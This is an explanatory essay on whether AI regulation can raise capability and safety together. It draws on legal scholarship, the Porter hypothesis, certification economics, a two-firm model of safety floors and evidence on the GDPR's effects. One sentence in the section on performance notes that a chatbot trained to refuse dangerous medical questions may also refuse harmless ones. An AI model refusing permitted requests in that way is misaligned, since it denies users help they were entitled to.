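# Can regulation speed up AI capability and improve safety at once?

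## What would it mean for a rule to raise capability and safety together?

AI regulation is the laws, official standards and supervision through which governments shape how companies build, test, sell and use artificial intelligence. It includes general laws that also cover AI, such as bans on deceptive selling, and laws written specifically for AI, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which places strict requirements on high-risk uses. Most people who argue publicly about these rules assume that strict rules make AI safer but slow its progress, and that loose rules do the reverse. Some scholars and officials disagree, and hold that a well-designed rule can make AI both more capable and safer than it would otherwise have been.

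### Who makes the claim and who denies it

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, made the best-known version of this argument. *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (Bradford, 2024) disputes the belief that Europe has few large technology companies because it regulates them heavily. European firms make up less than 4 per cent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American firms 73 per cent. Bradford attributes this gap instead to a fragmented digital market, shallow capital markets, bankruptcy law that punishes failure, and immigration policy that does little to attract foreign talent. Bradford concludes that a thriving technology sector does not need lenient rules and that strict rules do not inherently prevent one. This conclusion is quite modest, since it would hold even if the rules did nothing for innovation, as long as they did not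 hinder it.

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, goes further in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), writing that "well-designed regulation can deliver both" safety and innovation. Abiri concedes that bad rules do damage, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Abiri says it added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs and fell hardest on small banks. The claim therefore covers only "well-designed" rules. Unless people can recognise good design before they see the results, the claim can't be proved wrong, because any rule that slows progress can be called badly designed afterwards.

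*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem. It concludes that "innovation and regulation advance together", but it uses "innovation" to mean responsible innovation. By that definition, a powerful but harmful product is not an innovation, so a rule that blocks it does not reduce innovation. This is a defensible way to use the word, but it settles the disputed question by definition.

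Versions of the claim are common in American politics too. Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold wants states to put safeguards in place while supporting innovation (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). Miriam Vogel, head of the nonprofit EqualAI, made a similar case to a House panel in September 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel*). Critics of particular rules also describe the goal in these terms. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that warned in 2021 that the EU's AI Act would add overhead to all spending on AI, published *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* in 2026.

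Opponents of regulation mainly argue that it will make a country fall behind in a global AI race. In submissions to the US government in March 2025, which Abiri examines, OpenAI warned that development would move to places with little oversight, and Google wrote that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition. Opponents reason that money spent on compliance does not go into better models, that a review lasting months is a serious delay in a field that moves this fast, and that researchers and investors will leave for laxer countries. US Vice President JD Vance told the EU that its digital rules had made it "late to the race", according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025).

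President Trump has kept to that line. In September 2026 he said "we can put guardrails" on AI, but added that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". At the same talks, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

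The companies do not hold a single position. On 2 September, TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* reported that executives and US officials were lobbying together against new rules. Two weeks later, White reported in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that OpenAI and xAI had backed a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow the development of the most advanced systems. That call also does not support the claim that a rule can raise capability and safety together, because slowing down so that safety can catch up means giving up some capability for safety.

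Some scholars object for reasons that have little to do with a race. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that people reflexively demand new statutes and agencies for each new tool, from the printing press to generative AI, and that the urge to legislate is often stronger than the reasons for it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a more even-handed survey of the arguments, grants that good rules can stimulate innovation but warns that poor ones suppress it and entrench existing firms.

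### Three meanings of capability, two of safety

Much of this disagreement comes from people using "capability" and "safety" to mean different things. "Capability" can mean frontier capability, which is what the most advanced models can do, whether or not anyone is allowed to use them. It can also mean deployed performance, which is how well an AI product does its task for its users, or speed of adoption, which is how quickly people and organisations start using AI. Deployment friction, meaning the delay, cost and legal doubt between having a working system and lawfully using it, most directly affects adoption.

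In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar division. They separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the spread of those products through society, and argue that each moves at its own speed. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent of candidates on the American bar exam, but that is little evidence of how well it would do a lawyer's job. Adoption figures can also mislead, since about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, therefore uses a different measure for each stage: benchmarks for methods, trials with real users for products, and surveys for early adoption.

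"Safety" also has two meanings here. One is product safety, a low rate of injury, loss or rights violations from a particular product in use. The other is low catastrophic risk, a small chance of very large harm from advanced AI through misuse or loss of human control. A country can do well on one and badly on the other.

Epic, a company that makes hospital records software, sold a system to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system looked accurate in the company's own tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor recount that in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. One cause was a flaw in the training data, which recorded whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The model could use that information during testing, but it wasn't yet available in hospitals, where the system was supposed to warn doctors before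 treatment began.

Suppose a regulator now requires every such tool to pass a trial in hospitals that the developer does not control. This trial would probably have exposed the antibiotics flaw, so the rule improves both deployed performance and product safety. Adoption slows at first because every developer has to wait for the trial, even those with sound tools, and some patients whom those tools would have helped go without them in the meantime. Adoption might speed up later if hospitals come to trust the tools that pass. A sepsis trial does not change frontier capability or catastrophic risk. If the regulator instead let developers sell tools based on their own tests, tools would reach hospitals sooner, but more bad ones would get through. Whether either rule "raises capability" depends on which capability is meant and over what period.

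### Compared with what?

The answer also depends on whether the rule is compared with no rule at all or with a worse rule. Evidence that a rule can raise capability and safety together often comes from comparisons with a worse rule, but is then used in arguments about whether to have a rule at all.

Drug approval is the classic case of premarket review, in which a regulator checks a product before a company may sell it. After the drug thalidomide caused severe physical abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies, American law tightened this review and made rigorous clinical trials compulsory. Reviews became slow. A 1992 law and later reforms set fixed timetables and provided the resources to meet them, and the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. Abiri cites this drop as evidence against a trade-off between speed and safety. It is good evidence that a well-run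 review is faster than a badly run one, but it doesn't show whether 9.9 months of review brings more useful drugs to patients than no review would. A shorter wait is also not in itself a measure of safety.

The same pattern appears in China, which has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023. The mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, by roughly six months. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork had become standardized. The later process is clearly faster than the original, but it still causes a short delay compared with having no assessment.

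AI is hardly ever unregulated, even where no rule is specific to it. American agencies already apply general law on deception, discrimination and other harms to AI, as the International Center for Law & Economics points out in arguing against AI-specific statutes. Courts can also impose liability, the duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Premarket review delays every applicant, however careful. Liability applies only after someone is hurt, but a firm that cannot predict how a court will treat its product may hold back anyway. A new AI rule therefore usually replaces or adds to some existing mix of liability and premarket review, and its effect depends on how well that mix was working.

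A rule can raise capability and safety together only if developers are currently wasting something. If they were already getting the most safety possible at their current speed, any demand for more safety would have to slow them down. Why firms miss such gains is a question for economic theory, but it is easy enough to see where the waste might be.

A rule could raise both capability and safety by reducing duplicated tests. If fifty hospitals each run the same trial of the same sepsis tool, replacing those trials with one that all of them accept would free most of that effort. Some local testing would still be needed, because patients and working habits differ between hospitals, and the Epic tool's failure only became visible in use. Firms can also make such savings without government action. IBM reports that adopting shared standards for recording where data came from cut by 58 per cent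 the time it spent clearing outside data for use. Abiri counts this figure in favour of regulation, although no law required the change.

Rules can also speed adoption by removing legal doubt. Before 2016, it was unclear how American liability law applied to small drones. The Federal Aviation Administration then set definite requirements, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that drone use spread rapidly. They make a similar case for the ESIGN Act of 2000, which helped people trust online transactions by confirming that electronic signatures were legally valid. They call regulation versus diffusion "a false tradeoff", but warn that rules can freeze products into categories too early.

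Good products also go to waste when buyers don't know which ones to trust. A hospital that cannot tell a sound sepsis tool from a flawed one may sensibly refuse both. A credible test would let the hospital adopt the sound one, and the developer with the better product would gain most. In each of these cases, the possible gain is only as large as the waste. Once a rule has removed that waste, the next safety requirement slows progress as usual.

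### Harm per use and total harm

A rule that wins buyers' trust can still increase total harm, because people then use the product more. Suppose hospitals read 100,000 scans a year with an AI tool that makes 20 serious errors. A new rule halves the error rate, to 10 per 100,000. Hospitals trust the tool more and triple their use of it, to 300,000 scans. The tool now causes 30 serious errors a year, 50% more than before, even though harm per scan has halved. With use tripled, the error rate would have to fall to a third of its old level to keep the total from rising.

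Whether that is bad news depends on what would otherwise have happened to the extra 200,000 scans. If tired doctors would have read them and made 25 serious errors per 100,000, there would have been 50 errors among them. The old arrangement would then have produced 70 errors across all 300,000 scans, compared with 30 under the new one. If nobody would have taken the extra scans, the 20 errors among them are new harm, to be weighed against the benefit of finding any disease the scans revealed. Neither a falling accident rate nor a rising total is enough to tell which case applies.

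Sometimes harm per use falls so far that total harm falls too, even as use grows. Eguiluz and colleagues put a North American passenger's risk of a fatal crash in 1959 at one in 25,000 per flight, and the recent risk in the United States or the EU at one in 29 million. Flying would have had to grow more than a thousandfold before total deaths rose. But harm per use is nearly useless as a measure of catastrophic risk, because one event could outweigh any number of safe uses.

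### Did the rule cause it?

Eguiluz and colleagues credit regulation with the improvement in aviation. Regulation surely contributed, but engines, navigation and pilot training also improved over the same decades, and we can't tell from the accident rate alone how much each one helped. Bradford's warning about Europe applies here too: anyone who attributes a country's results to its rules first has to account for everything else that differs.

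Britain's financial regulator runs a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited scheme in which firms test products under its supervision, with guidance and sometimes relief from rules. Abiri repeats a figure that firms which completed testing there received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. That gap could partly be a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who applied or was chosen and not from the policy. The regulator chose the firms from among the applicants, and the figure leaves out any that dropped out, so investors might have favoured the remaining firms anyway. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* cites a study that addresses part of this problem by comparing participants with similar firms outside the scheme. The study still found that participants raised significantly more capital. But neither comparison measures how well the products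 performed once deployed or how safe they were.

The other idea, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group that a policy affects with the change in a similar group that it does not. Suppose one region requires outside trials for diagnostic tools and its neighbour does not. Over three years, the share of hospitals using such tools rises from 20 to 50 per cent in the first region and from 20 to 40 per cent in the second. The estimated effect of the rule is the difference between the two increases, 10 percentage points, rather than the 30 that a simple before-and-after comparison would give. The method assumes that the share would have risen by the same amount in both regions without the rule, and researchers usually check this by seeing whether the two regions followed the same trend in earlier years.

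A rule supports the claim that regulation can raise capability and safety together if both improved, somebody measured both, and the rule caused the improvement. Few of the favourite examples meet all three conditions. For drones, the evidence is a rapid rise in registered aircraft, certified pilots and kinds of use. These figures measure adoption, and they come without an accident rate or a comparison country. The numbers of registered aircraft and certified pilots would also rise under any rule that made registration and certificates compulsory, even if nobody flew more.

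## Why might a rule leave the firms it binds better off?

Economists usually assume that a firm will voluntarily make its product safer if that raises its profit. On this assumption, a safety rule can only cost the firm money, because it forces the firm to do something it has already rejected. Anyone who argues that a rule can raise firms' profits has to explain why firms don't take the profitable step themselves. Managers may overlook it, buyers may not notice the improvement and so refuse to pay for it, or the step may be profitable only if another firm does its part too.

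### Savings that firms overlook

Most research on whether rules help or hurt innovation is about pollution, as Abiri notes. Its central idea is the Porter hypothesis, Harvard Business School professor Michael Porter's 1991 argument that strict environmental rules often make firms more competitive. *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (Porter and van der Linde, 1995) supports this with case studies. Raytheon, an American electronics and defence company, had to stop cleaning circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists first thought this impossible, but they found a reusable cleaning agent that cost less to use and improved the average quality of the boards. Robbins, a jewellery company, faced closure for breaking its wastewater permits. It spent $220,000 on a system that purifies and reuses its plating water, compared with about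 $500,000 for a conventional treatment plant. The system also saved more than $115,000 a year.

Porter and van der Linde argue that firms can overlook profitable improvements because they have many possibilities to look into and limited attention. Economists often assume instead that firms would already have made any such improvements. In the US government's Green Lights programme, firms reviewed their electricity use and received advice on saving it. Nearly 80 per cent of the lighting upgrades they reported paid for themselves within two years, yet the firms had not made them before joining. Because the programme was voluntary, it is better evidence for giving firms advice than for compelling them to act.

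Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, replied that such savings are special cases and tiny compared with the cost of controlling pollution. With hundreds of thousands of regulated firms in the United States, they argued, it would be hard not to find a few that had gained. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, they put 1992 spending on pollution control at $102 billion and the savings at less than $2 billion. Dow Chemical, one of Porter and van der Linde's best cases, spent $250,000 redesigning a process and saved $2.4 million a year. But officials at Dow and three other companies from the case studies said environmental protection was still a significant net cost to them.

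Later theorists tried to explain why profit-seeking firms would pass up profitable investments. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) reviews their explanations. In some models, managers put off good investments because the cost comes now and the benefit later, and a rule ends the delay. In others, managers exaggerate the cost of new technology to get more money out of the firm. In a third group, even firms with well-behaved managers do too little research because rivals can copy part of what they learn. A rule that makes all the firms invest in research can then leave them all richer.

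Economists now distinguish three versions of the hypothesis. The weak version is that environmental rules cause firms to innovate more, whether or not they profit from it. The narrow version is that flexible rules, which set a goal and let firms choose the method, encourage more innovation than rules that prescribe a technology. The strong version is that the innovation often more than repays the cost of complying. Only the strong version implies that the rules often leave the regulated firms better off.

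The weak version has held up fairly well. In a 1997 study that Ambec and colleagues describe, a 1 per cent rise in spending on pollution control was associated with a 0.15 per cent rise in research spending, but not with more patents overall. Later studies that counted only environmental patents mostly found an increase. That doesn't show that firms became more inventive in general, since American paper mills under stricter rules seem to have shifted investment from productivity to pollution control.

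The evidence for the narrow version is more mixed. In 1990 the United States began to replace fixed technical requirements for sulphur dioxide with permits that power companies could trade. The old rules gave a plant burning high-sulphur coal no reason to remove more than 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide, whereas under the new ones every extra ton removed was worth money. Complying turned out much cheaper than forecast, although it still cost the industry money overall. *Revisiting the Porter Hypothesis*, a statistical synthesis of 58 papers, concludes that the narrow version is right, but it also finds that command-and-control (prescriptive) rules were the most effective at driving green innovation, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

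The strong version has done worst in tests. Lanoie and colleagues tested all three versions in *Environmental policy, innovation and performance*, using a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven industrialised countries. According to Ambec and colleagues, stricter rules led to more innovation, which improved business results, but not by enough to cover the direct cost of the rules. The result may change over time. In a separate study of 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec, stricter rules reduced productivity in the first year, but gains over the next three years more than offset the loss.

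Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, pooled more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most common result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common in studies of countries and regions than in studies of firms and industries. Cohen and Tubb consider this consistent with the strong version, but a country can gain from a rule while many of the firms under it lose. The OECD notes that a new rule may drive some firms out of the market and shift production to more productive ones. *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness* (2024) reports support for the weak and narrow versions and conflicting results for the strong one.

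Abiri cites a 2017 review which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. If so, the rules have rarely ruined industries or paid for themselves. These studies are also little help in judging "well-designed" rules, because most of them measure how strict a rule is by what firms spend on complying, and a well-designed rule can cost firms as much as a badly designed one.

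### Buyers who cannot judge quality

Even a manager who spots every profitable improvement will not make one that customers cannot see. Suppose that half of all sepsis-warning tools are sound and worth $100,000 each to a hospital, and the other half are flawed and worth nothing. A sound tool costs $60,000 to supply and a flawed one costs $20,000. A hospital that can't tell them apart will pay at most $50,000, the average value. Makers of sound tools lose money at that price, so they leave the market. Hospitals then expect every remaining tool to be flawed and stop buying. Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars.

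Now suppose an independent examiner offers to test any tool for $10,000, and only sound tools pass. A certified tool costs $70,000 to supply, including the test, and is worth $100,000, which leaves $30,000 for the hospital and the maker to share. Sound tools return to the market while flawed ones stay off it, so adoption and product safety both improve. The makers of sound tools gain even though they pay for the test.

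The gain depends on the test's accuracy. If a quarter of the flawed tools also pass, a certified tool is worth $80,000 on average and the market survives. If half of them pass, the average falls to about $67,000, less than a sound tool costs to supply, and the market collapses again. A certificate based on Epic's own tests of its sepsis system would have made hospitals trust the system more without protecting anyone.

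Certification may not need to be a legal requirement. In this example, makers of sound tools would pay for the test voluntarily, and hospitals could ignore any tool without a certificate. The law can still help if examiners depend on income from the firms they examine, which gives them a reason to be lenient. A government can license the examiners and punish false certificates. But making certificates compulsory for everyone also imposes the cost on products whose quality buyers can already judge.

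Somebody also has to pay for the checking, and buyers have to believe the result. Two recent papers model these problems as games. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), journalists investigate whether developers have made safe products and tell users, who bear the cost of the investigation. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), users use the regulator's reputation to decide whether to trust a product. If real buyers behave like this, a certificate from a regulator with a poor record will do little to increase sales, even if the test behind it is good.

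A legal minimum standard can also help firms by making them all raise quality together. Ambec and colleagues describe a 2009 model by André and colleagues in which a few firms sell competing products of different environmental quality. The firms might all earn more if they all raised their quality, but none will do so alone.

### Firms that depend on each other's work

A similar problem can arise between firms that work on the same product. A general developer trains an AI model for many uses, and a specialist adapts it for one of them, such as reading scans. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model how much each of the two will spend on safety. The game runs in this order:

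1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two firms bargain over how to split the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model up to some level of safety, or walks away.
4. The specialist adapts the model and can make it safer still, or walks away.
5. The product earns revenue and the firms split it as agreed. If either of them walked away, both get nothing.

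In the simplest version, safety is the product's only attribute. Let β₀ be the level of safety after the developer's work and β₁ the level in the finished product. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue of r, and the developer's share of it is δ. The payoffs are:

Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The squared terms are the costs of safety work, so each further improvement costs more than the one before. The numbers c₀ and c₁ set how expensive the work is for each firm. This example sets r, c₀ and c₁ to 1 and assumes the firms split the revenue equally. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparisons matter.

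With no rules, each extra unit of safety earns 1, but the firm that adds it keeps only half. Each firm therefore stops after adding 0.25, when the next unit would cost it more than 0.5. Final safety is 0.5. Each firm gets half of the 0.5 in revenue and spends 0.25², or 0.0625, which leaves 0.1875.

The two firms together would earn most if each added 0.5. Final safety would then be 1, and each would get 0.5 in revenue, spend 0.25 and keep 0.25. A promise to do this would not hold, because once the developer has added its 0.5, the specialist can add just 0.25 and earn 0.3125, which is more than the 0.25 it would get by keeping its word. The developer would be left with 0.125, less than it earns when nobody promises anything. The developer expects this, so it doesn't do the extra work. Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist make the promise binding, because the specialist can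 no longer break it. Laufer and colleagues call this kind of rule a commitment device.

Their payoff formulas also show what happens if the regulator binds only one of the firms, with the split still equal:

| Floor | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 on developer only | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
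| 0.49 on specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 1 on specialist only | 0.293 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 on developer, 1 on specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The floor of 0.49 on the specialist alone makes the product less safe than it would be with no rule. Without a floor, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, so any work the developer does makes the final product safer and raises revenue. With the floor, the specialist has to get the product to 0.49 even if the developer has done nothing. The developer can therefore stop its safety work and still collect half the revenue, 0.245, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before. The specialist does all the work and barely makes a profit. Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 on the specialist alone has this effect. Lower floors change nothing,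 because the developer earns more by continuing to work.

A floor of 1 on the specialist alone makes the product much safer, but the developer takes all the profit and does just enough safety work to keep the specialist in the deal.

Laufer and colleagues prove that neither effect depends on an equal split. As long as both firms get some of the revenue, some floor on the specialist alone lowers safety, and some pair of floors raises safety and both firms' profits. The proofs assume squared costs and revenue that rises in a straight line with safety. The split does affect how much the developer cuts its contribution to safety. In one worked example, the firms see the floor of 0.49 and then choose the split that maximises their combined profit. The developer gets about 88 per cent of the revenue and adds 0.245, hardly less than it would without a rule, but final safety still falls to 0.49.

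This is a reason for caution about laws that regulate particular uses of AI but not the underlying model. Porter and van der Linde also distrusted lax rules, for a different reason. They thought a firm under a lax rule would add a filter at the end of its process, while a strict rule would make it rethink the process itself.

The two firms may not need a regulator, though. If an inspector can measure safety well enough to enforce a floor, the firms could write the same floor into a contract, with a penalty for missing it. The model leaves this option out. A public rule may still be cheaper when one developer supplies thousands of specialists and would otherwise have to negotiate with and check each of them. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the need for commitment may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

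### What happens to performance

The model so far covers only safety and profit, so it does not yet support the claim that a rule can also raise capability. Laufer and colleagues also study products that have both safety and performance, where performance is closest to deployed performance. They derive formulas for the firms' best choices but prove no general theorem about performance, relying instead on simulations, including 49,686 games with different floors and revenue splits.

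In the basic version of the model, safety and performance earn the same revenue, and work on one does not affect the cost of the other. The firms' combined profit is again highest with safety floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist. Under the payoff formulas, all of this gain comes from safety, since performance is 0.5 with or without the floors. The firms would jointly earn more if performance were 1, but each keeps only part of the revenue from its own work on performance, and a safety floor doesn't change that.

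Some of the simulated rules raise performance, and the best combinations of performance and safety come from safety floors on both firms. But in the basic version, performance can rise only when the floors are so demanding that the specialist is about to leave the market. The developer then has to offer it a better model to keep it in, and the specialist makes zero profit. No safety floor in this version can therefore improve performance and leave both firms better off.

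The results change when work on safety makes work on performance cheaper or more expensive. If performance work becomes cheaper, floors on both firms lead them to invest in both and even to exceed the required level of safety. If it becomes more expensive, they invest less in performance. The simulations can't be used to determine which case is more realistic, because Laufer and colleagues choose this relationship before running them. Both probably occur. For example, removing the antibiotics flaw from the sepsis tool would have made it safer and more useful, but training a chatbot to refuse dangerous medical questions can also make it refuse harmless ones.

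### What the regulator and the buyers have to know

To set good floors, the regulator in this model has to know a lot about the firms' business. In the equal-split example, the floors that backfire are just below the safety level the firms would have reached anyway. A cautious regulator could easily set such a floor by writing current practice into law, with a little slack, and applying the rule only to specialists. The regulator can also set the floors too high. If it raises both by 50%, to 0.75 and 1.5, the product becomes safer still, but each firm's profit falls back to 0.1875, what it earned with no rule. At floors of 1 and 2, both profits are zero.

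Misjudging demand is just as costly. Suppose the regulator sets floors of 0.5 and 1, but buyers pay only half as much for safety as the regulator expected. Each firm then earns nothing, compared with about 0.047 without the rule. If buyers pay any less than that, both firms drop out and there is no product.

The specialists in Laufer and colleagues' model do not compete with one another. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) adds competition between them and has them bargain over the developer's fee after the developer has done its safety work. Weak floors do not backfire in that model. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and its lack of competition and explicit bargaining. Judging by the formulas, the reason may be more specific: Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever the developer has done, whereas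 Tsoy's specialists aim for a fixed level of safety and do less when the developer does more. A floor below that level changes nothing, because they would have met the floor anyway. Neither paper tests which assumption is closer to how AI companies behave.

Tsoy also finds that competition generally leads specialists to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may spend too little, because its fees recover only part of the value its safety work gives the specialists. A moderate safety floor for the developer can then raise the industry's total profit. But the developer had already chosen the level that suited it best, so the specialists gain at its expense unless somebody compensates it. Tsoy suggests a subsidy, which the government could partly fund by taxing the industry. Strict floors cut profits and could drive the developer out of the market.

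The main model in each paper has only one developer, so neither model can describe a race between developers. Both papers also assume that the regulator can enforce its floors. Laufer and colleagues treat safety as a single number that everyone can measure, but safety was not such a number for the Epic tool.

Laufer and colleagues' result also depends on buyers noticing safety and paying for it. If buyers don't, a safety floor only adds cost, and the firms have no lost profit to recover by working together. A trustworthy certificate could fix this for a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, because the hospital suffers when the tool fails. It would help much less when the harm falls on strangers. For example, a company buying a customer-service chatbot has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help someone else build a weapon. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk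 and covers only smaller errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice.

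## When have technology rules slowed innovation?

The best-studied case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that the EU adopted in April 2016 and began applying on 25 May 2018. It covers any firm that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the firm is based. Firms must let people see, correct and delete their data, and often need their consent to use it for advertising. The GDPR limits the data that many AI products need, although it is not an AI law, and economists have had years to measure its effects. Privacy counts here as a form of product safety because misuse of personal data violates people's rights.

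### Apps that left and apps that never came

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google Play, the main app store for Android phones, from mid-2016 to late 2019. The store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and almost a million fewer a year later. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter before the GDPR took effect, and 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when it did. The number of new apps also fell by 47 per cent.

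The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3 per cent of total usage. The missing new apps probably matter more. Suppose an app costs €10,000 to build and its developer expects it to earn €12,000. If the GDPR adds €1,500 to the cost and cuts advertising income by €1,000, an expected profit of €2,000 becomes a loss of €500, and the developer never builds it. The smaller groups of apps launched after the GDPR also had a 45 per cent smaller share of usage, a fall almost as large as the one in their number. This suggests that developers could not reliably predict which apps people would want, so the missing apps were not only unpopular ones, whose loss would hardly matter. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent. Janßen and colleagues estimate that users would eventually lose 32 per cent of the value they get from apps if success is pure chance, or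 17.5 per cent if developers can predict it slightly.

They also measured privacy by the share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to location or contacts. That share fell from about 50 per cent before the law to about 44 per cent afterwards. Part of the fall continued an earlier trend, and allowing for this cuts the estimated effect from 6.5 percentage points to 2.3. Using other researchers' estimates of what people would pay to avoid such permissions, they value the privacy gain at between $1.13 and $11.25 per user a year, against a loss of $28.74. If the 17.5 per cent figure is used instead, the loss is about $16, still more than the gain. But they have little confidence in the dollar value of the loss, and counting permissions leaves out other benefits, such as better security for data that firms already hold.

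It is also unclear how much of the damage the GDPR caused, because Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison. In the year after the law took effect, 42 per cent of apps by EU developers disappeared, as did 38 to 50 per cent of apps by developers in six other countries, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the law had effects worldwide, but something else that affected the whole store could have produced the same figures.

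Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google's removal of outdated apps, rather than the GDPR, caused the drop in apps on Google Play. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to work with recent versions of Android, and it then removed many that nobody had updated. The store lost 116,654 apps in one day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied. The number of apps in Apple's store stayed level as the law took effect, then resumed a slow decline that had begun in 2016. Janßen and colleagues note that the apps that left Google Play had received few updates and take this as a sign that developers didn't want to pay for compliance, but a purge of outdated apps would produce the same pattern.

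The fall in new apps is harder to blame on Google, because launches fell by about half in Apple's store too. But launches in both stores began to fall in 2017, before the GDPR took effect, and were still falling on Google Play in 2020. Developers may have anticipated the law, or the market may have been maturing. The most direct evidence is a survey of 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. So the GDPR did deter some apps, though probably far fewer than a third of the store. Bradford adds that some of the missing apps were probably copies of others, in which case losing them did not reduce innovation.

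### Investors and data

Venture capital allows a better comparison. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) used difference-in-differences to compare EU and US deals before and after the law. It found 17.6 per cent fewer EU deals, and 39.6 per cent less money per deal, than the American trend implied, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*. Jia, Jin and Wagman later used data from 2014 to 2019 and added countries such as Canada, India and Japan, as they explain in Competition Policy International. The published article, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, still reports falls in the number of deals and the money raised. The effects were much smaller between the law's adoption in 2016 and its start in 2018.

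New firms, firms that work with data and firms that sell to consumers lost the most. This pattern points to the GDPR, since a general slowdown in Europe would have been less likely to hit firms that handle data especially hard. The size of the effect is less certain. If an investor moves a deal from Berlin to Boston, the method counts it twice, as one fewer in the EU and one more in the United States. The estimate then overstates Europe's loss, and worldwide investment may not have fallen. Jia and colleagues measured deals and money but not privacy, so their results can't show whether the firms that lost funding were the ones that would have misused data.

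The GDPR also made data harder to get. Bradford describes a survey of AI startups, which often rely on data from other firms because they have too few customers to train their algorithms on their own data. The law made that data more expensive to collect and analyse. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) reports that Goldberg and colleagues, using data from Adobe, a software company, found that page views and online sales fell by 12 per cent after the law took effect. Some of that fall may be due to missing records, because tracking software can't count visitors who refuse tracking. The figure also doesn't show whether privacy improved. Janßen and colleagues cite two studies which found that websites shared data with fewer outside companies after the GDPR, but only temporarily, and that the market for web technology became more concentrated.

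The GDPR may have changed the kind of innovation as well as the amount. Bradford cites a 2012 review by the economist Knut Blind for the view that strict rules encourage radical innovation and lenient ones encourage small improvements. But Blind and two colleagues later found that the GDPR seemed to have pushed firms from radical innovation towards small improvements. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) is a paper for a Brussels think tank, with support from Amazon and Microsoft among others. It calls this finding concerning but concludes that rules can help or hurt innovation depending on their design.

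### Why small firms pay more

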